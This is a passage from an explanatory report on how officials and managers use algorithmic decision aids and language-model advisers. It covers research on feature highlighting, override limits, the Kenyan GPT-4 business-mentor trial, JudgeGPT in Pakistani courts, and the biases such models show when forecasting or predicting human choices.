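A Canadian border agency tool called Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register that Das and colleagues studied. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller reading it could not tell whether officers treat a flag as a hint or as an order. The agency may train its officers well, which a study of the register alone would not show. The entry would be much more informative if the agency added how many flags officers dismissed last year and what an audit of those cases found.

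### Showing facts without a recommendation

If officials do best when they know something the model doesn't, a system could point them to the most relevant facts and leave the prediction to them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) develops the theory of such a system, which chooses a few facts from each file to show to a person who has no time to read the rest. The person can verify these facts more easily than a score.

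Suppose a defendant with no warning signs has a 5% chance of missing court, and each of four possible signs adds 10 percentage points. One defendant in ten has any given sign. A particular defendant has only the third and fourth signs, so the true risk is 25%. The judge's screen has room to show whether two of the signs are present. If it always covers the first two, it shows that both are absent. A judge who assumes the average for the other two adds one point for each and estimates 7%. If the screen instead picks the most surprising facts, it shows that the third and fourth signs are present, and the same judge estimates 27%.

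Guo and Spiess call this judge naive because she ignores how the program chose the facts. A sophisticated judge would also learn from the facts it left out. If the screen showed one sign as present and one as absent, she would realise that the other two must be absent too, because the program would have shown them if they were present. Choosing the best facts to show sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable, and a display designed for them can badly mislead naive readers. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

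In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error in price estimates by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some true facts are misleading. A large garage usually suggests an expensive house, so leaving out the garage when the house is cheap improves a naive reader's estimate. But the program apparently knew the prices when it chose the facts, and a court can't know in advance who will miss a hearing. A defendant might also object to a program that withholds true facts from a judge, even to improve the judge's predictions. The simulation didn't include real readers, so it is not yet known whether officials would use the facts as the theory assumes.

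### Limiting exceptions

An agency could also limit how often its staff override the default. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, point out that such limits often exist already, because supervisors have limited patience and some services have few places. They model a caseworker who assigns homeless households to a basic shelter or to scarce transitional housing and can override the default a fixed number of times. The caseworker's best policy is to use an override only if its benefit exceeds the value of saving it for later.

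Suppose a caseworker has one override to use in the next two weeks. Each week, there is a 50% chance that an override would do no good, a 25% chance that it would add 2 months of stable housing and a 25% chance that it would add 10. An override saved for the second week is worth 3 months on average, so in the first week the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 months but take a gain of 10. This choice depends on how unequal the gains are, so multiplying them all by the same number would not change it. If every useful override added 6 months, the caseworker should use the override the first time it would help.

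In records from St. Louis, caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places had just opened, as the model predicts. They also did so more often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, which could reflect staffing. The researchers had to infer the usual pattern from past assignments, so not every departure was a deliberate override.

A limit on overrides makes people save them for the cases they think most important, but it doesn't help them recognise those cases. In the bail study, the better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so the same limit for everyone would block good overrides along with bad ones. It could also be unfair to a family whose case came up after the caseworker had run out of overrides.

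### Measuring what happens with repeated use

Most trials of decision aids treat each decision as if it were the user's first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose screeners who have never had a score make the right decision 70% of the time. Their accuracy rises to 78% on the first day with one, then falls to 74% after a year as they stop checking the records. If the system then goes down, their accuracy drops to 66%.

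The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points and the habituation effect is a loss of 4, so the global effect is a lasting gain of 4 points. The skilling effect, which is how using the tool changes people's unaided work, is a loss of 4 points.

In a common type of trial, each person sees the score for a random half of their cases. If that were enough exposure to change the screeners' habits, the measured gain would be 8 points (74% versus 66%), twice the real one. Wang and Baiocchi instead recommend assigning some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. A county that introduced a score this way with newly hired screeners could find out whether people who learn the job with a score still open the records behind it.

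## Managers advised by language models

A risk score estimates one thing that its designers chose in advance, such as how likely a defendant is to miss court. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language, can respond to almost anything a manager types. For example, the owner of a motorcycle-spares shop in Kenya told a model that customers were drifting to competitors with the same prices and quality, and asked how to get them back.

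A language model can suggest causes, propose remedies and argue for one of them, so it can help with all three of Simon's phases of decision-making (intelligence, design and choice). Earlier designers had to model a decision before they could support it. San Jose's police, for instance, needed a map of 273 zones and a month of call records. A shop owner can ask a language model about a one-off, undefined problem without any such preparation. But nobody has defined what a good answer would be, or checked earlier answers to the same question against what happened.

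AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* cites a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster as evidence that government ministers also use chatbots to structure their ideas.

### An adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested a language-model adviser in a field experiment from May to November 2023. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as farms, food stalls and clothes shops, through an advertisement that did not mention AI. They gave 322 of them, chosen at random, access through WhatsApp to an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 got business training guides. The researchers then asked all the owners about their revenue and profit for about two and a half months.

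The researchers instructed the model to act as a mentor for Kenyans with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five "easy-to-implement" strategies, avoiding costly ones. Owners could type a strategy's number to read more about it. The researchers also warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong.

| Owners | Effect on revenue and profit | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
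|---|---|---|
| All | No significant effect | 0.32 |
| Below the median before the trial | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Above the median before the trial | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The harm to weaker businesses is therefore better established than the benefit to stronger ones, though the difference between the two groups is also statistically significant.

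The two groups asked about similar topics and got similar advice. The typical weaker owner who asked anything sent nine messages, and the typical stronger one sent eight. Otis and colleagues think the difference in results came from which suggestions the owners acted on. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), they write that weaker owners tended to pick generic ideas, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, which raised costs without bringing in enough business. Stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their situation, such as renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe or selling cold sodas to people waiting at a car wash.

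The owners' descriptions of what they had changed partly support this. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. But among stronger owners without the assistant, the share was 55%. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general, so weaker owners must have used them in the wrong place or done them badly. The researchers inferred judgment from what owners did and how their businesses fared, and didn't measure it separately.

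The paper and the later article also conflict on how many owners already used tools like ChatGPT. The paper's appendix reports that 36% already used ChatGPT every week, while the later article reports that 80% had never used such a tool. If the first figure is right, some of the control group had a similar adviser, and the true effects could be larger than those measured.

### Judges and caseworkers

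If weaker users lack the judgment to use a language model well, training might help. David Holtz, one of the researchers in Kenya, told Columbia Business School that some evidence supports adding human coaches. A much larger trial with public officials gives stronger evidence.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The JudgeGPT training took nine hours and covered which tasks suited the tool and how to check its output. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes JudgeGPT as a version of GPT-4 that searches about 129,000 rulings and laws and cites what it finds.

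Access to JudgeGPT alone had little effect. Judges with the specific training used it about four times as much as those with the general course, and a district with a moderate share of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 cases fell slightly. The training also led judges to request more editing and summarising and to ask fewer broad legal questions, where language models are more likely to invent things. Judges also became more likely to decide a case themselves before using JudgeGPT to write up the reasons.

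These are the best results so far for officials, but they mostly concern the work around a decision, such as paperwork. A judge who finishes that work faster can resolve more cases without making better decisions. The quality of rulings did not seem to fall, though a language model made the main comparison and two lawyers checked its method.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers who handle American benefit programmes. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. This is the opposite of the Kenyan pattern, in which the people who most needed help did worse. A likely reason is that caseworkers can find out who qualifies for food aid from a policy manual, but no such manual explains how to win back customers. Use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in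 Los Angeles.

There is less evidence on officials who make policy. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a registered trial of whether a language-model platform leads Sri Lankan officials to use more research, but it runs until January 2028.

### Executives and a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, reported in the Harvard Business Review, in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed the question with peers, and others consulted ChatGPT. Those who consulted ChatGPT were more optimistic and overconfident than those who talked to peers, and their forecasts were less accurate.

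The accuracy result depends on a single share price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share costs $140, the ChatGPT users forecast $146 and the peer groups forecast $138. If the price ends at $135, the ChatGPT users are wrong by $11 and the peer groups by $3. If it ends at $150, the errors are $4 and $12. Recruiting another thousand executives would not help, because they would all be forecasting the same price. Researchers would need many shares and many months to find out whether consulting ChatGPT or peers gives better forecasts.

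The difference in optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did afterwards. However, the researchers chose Nvidia because its share price had risen so much, so the difference may be peculiar to shares like that.

The optimism may come from the models themselves. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend past trends too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. A model that extends trends in this way will probably forecast a further rise when given a rising chart. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026) adds that the models can explain these biases correctly and still show them, and that changing the instructions helps only modestly.

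### Predicting what people will choose

An adviser also needs some idea of how the person receiving the advice makes decisions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict a person's choice in 9,831 problems, each offering a choice between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The researchers compared the models' predictions with the real choices and with a rule that always takes the higher expected value.

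| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |

These figures are for models that reasoned step by step before answering. Without that reasoning, their predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes did not depend on the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

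Like language models, people tend to treat other people's choices as more rational than they are. In a second test, the models inferred how strongly someone liked an item from what that person had chosen and rejected. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. A manager may therefore find a model's account of a colleague's motives convincing because the manager makes the same mistake.

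An adviser may infer a manager's aims from past choices. Suppose a parks manager has renewed a $30,000 mowing contract three years in a row, although another firm would do the work for $24,000. The adviser must judge whether the current firm's service is worth the extra $6,000 to the manager, and at first treats both answers as equally likely. If the manager compares the firms every year and picks the one that better fits their aims 95% of the time, the adviser can be over 99.9% sure after three renewals that the service is worth the extra money to the manager.

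But the manager may be satisficing. Suppose the manager compares firms only one year in five, and otherwise renews because the grass looks fine. The chance of a renewal is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 if the service is worth the money and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 if it isn't. After three renewals, the probability that it is worth the money is

0.99³ / (0.99³ + 0.81³) = 0.65

An adviser that wrongly assumes yearly comparisons will go on recommending expensive mowing to someone who might be glad to save $6,000.

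An adviser makes the same kind of error when it overlooks how managers distort probabilities. In the wildfire example, a manager paid $1 million to remove a 1% chance of $50 million in damage. An adviser that assumes the manager uses probabilities correctly would conclude that the manager values avoiding this damage at $100 million or more, and would recommend paying $50 million to remove a 50% chance of it. Under prospect theory, the manager would pay only about $20 million.

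Liu and colleagues didn't test advice of this kind, so these are possible consequences of their finding. A designer can avoid much of the problem by having the model prompt the manager for the options they looked at and what would have been good enough.

### Biases in newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models, and related studies have mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering choose by expected gain unless told otherwise, but it tested the models' own choices, not their predictions about people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer more like humans on preference tasks, while large advanced ones often answer rationally on belief tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models predicted lottery choices from people's age, gender,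 education and income. Both overestimated people's caution, which is a different error from assuming that people maximise expected value.

The most recent evidence shows that wording still affects models' answers. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. A short context, such as a routine replacement or a possible upgrade, preceded the question. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often after a context that suggested pleasure as after one that suggested practicality. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

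A language model can reasonably change its recommendation when a buyer mentions a treat, because the buyer has revealed something about what they want. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised premium choices by 36%, which is harder to defend because the buyer kept any unspent balance either way. A manager may get a different recommendation by describing a software purchase as an upgrade rather than a renewal, and can easily check by asking both ways.

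A biased model can still reduce its users' biases. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of problems. Some participants got no advice, while others had to message Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 before answering.

| Bias | Measure | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra people keeping a worse meeting room after paying $300 instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
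| Outcome bias | Extra people switching to a route that is late more often, after one bad trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Shift in the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 |

Advice worsened a fourth bias, the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar, better one look more attractive. The model identified the decoy in a list of magazine subscriptions but then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

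People did no better on new problems once they lost access to the model, so they had not learned to avoid the biases. The size of the improvements is also uncertain, because only 70% of the people who had to consult the model finished properly, compared with 94% of those without it. Even fewer finished properly with a version that prompted them to reflect instead of giving answers, and that version didn't significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect. As with the caseworkers, direct advice worked best where the problem had a known answer.

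### A second opinion

Officials may soon compare advice from their agency's system with advice from a personal AI assistant. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran an online game in which 69 people forecast figures for a city. When players saw advice from both an official system and a personal assistant, they gave some weight to each and about a third of the total weight to their own first guess.

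Suppose the correct figure is 100. A manager's first guess and the city's system both match it, but the assistant's estimate is 130. A manager who weights all three equally settles on 110. The city could cancel the error by having its system report 70, but a manager who never asked the assistant would then settle on 85. If half of the managers ask, the best report in Liu and Sinchaisri's model is about 91, which leaves those who don't ask at 95 and those who do at 107.

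The calculation shows why the agency can't solve this problem by adjusting its own number. Doing so would also fill its records with figures it knew to be wrong, and staff who found out would have good reason to ignore them. Having staff record what the assistant said would be safer.

### Wider search or an earlier stop

Language models may help managers consider options that their own careers would not bring to mind. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) contrasts one person's limited experience with the millions of comparable cases that the models draw on. Managers can also request each further option with almost no effort, and people should examine more options when it is easier to do so, as they did at Westinghouse.

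The stronger Kenyan owners fit this account. With the assistant, they used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent", "headphones" and "rabbit", to describe the changes they had made. This suggests that their ideas were more unusual. The weaker owners' descriptions showed no such increase.

The opposing argument is that a language model can make almost any option look good enough to a satisficer, who then stops searching. The model gives reasons, benefits and instructions with each suggestion, whether or not the suggestion suits the business. A hypothetical manager, for example, examines ideas one at a time and adopts the first that passes inspection.

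| | Ideas that are good | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Ideas examined | Chance that the adopted idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% | 80% | 30% | 2.2 | 53% |
| Assistant, careful manager | 40% | 80% | 30% | 2.0 | 64% |
| Assistant, easily persuaded manager | 40% | 95% | 70% | 1.25 | 48% |

The assistant's ideas are better on average than the manager's own, and the careful manager benefits. The easily persuaded manager usually stops at the first idea and ends up worse off than without help. This would produce the split that Otis and colleagues found, even if both managers received the same list of ideas.

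None of these experiments counted how many options people considered before choosing, so the evidence on search is indirect. The Kenyan assistant offered several options at once and still led weaker owners toward the most familiar ones, which suggests that a longer list is not enough to broaden their search. Its instructions to suggest strategies that were easy to implement may have contributed, since cutting a price takes little time.

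Managers may also need help finding uses for the technology. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it, mostly in product development and strategy. The help came from other firms' examples, not a model's advice, but the result suggests that firms had been stopping their search too soon.

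A designer could try to keep managers looking for alternatives by asking them to write down an option of their own, and what would make an option good enough, before the model shows its list. The manager would then have a standard that the model's prose had not influenced. Researchers could test whether this works by logging how many options each manager opens, which one they adopt and what happens to the business.
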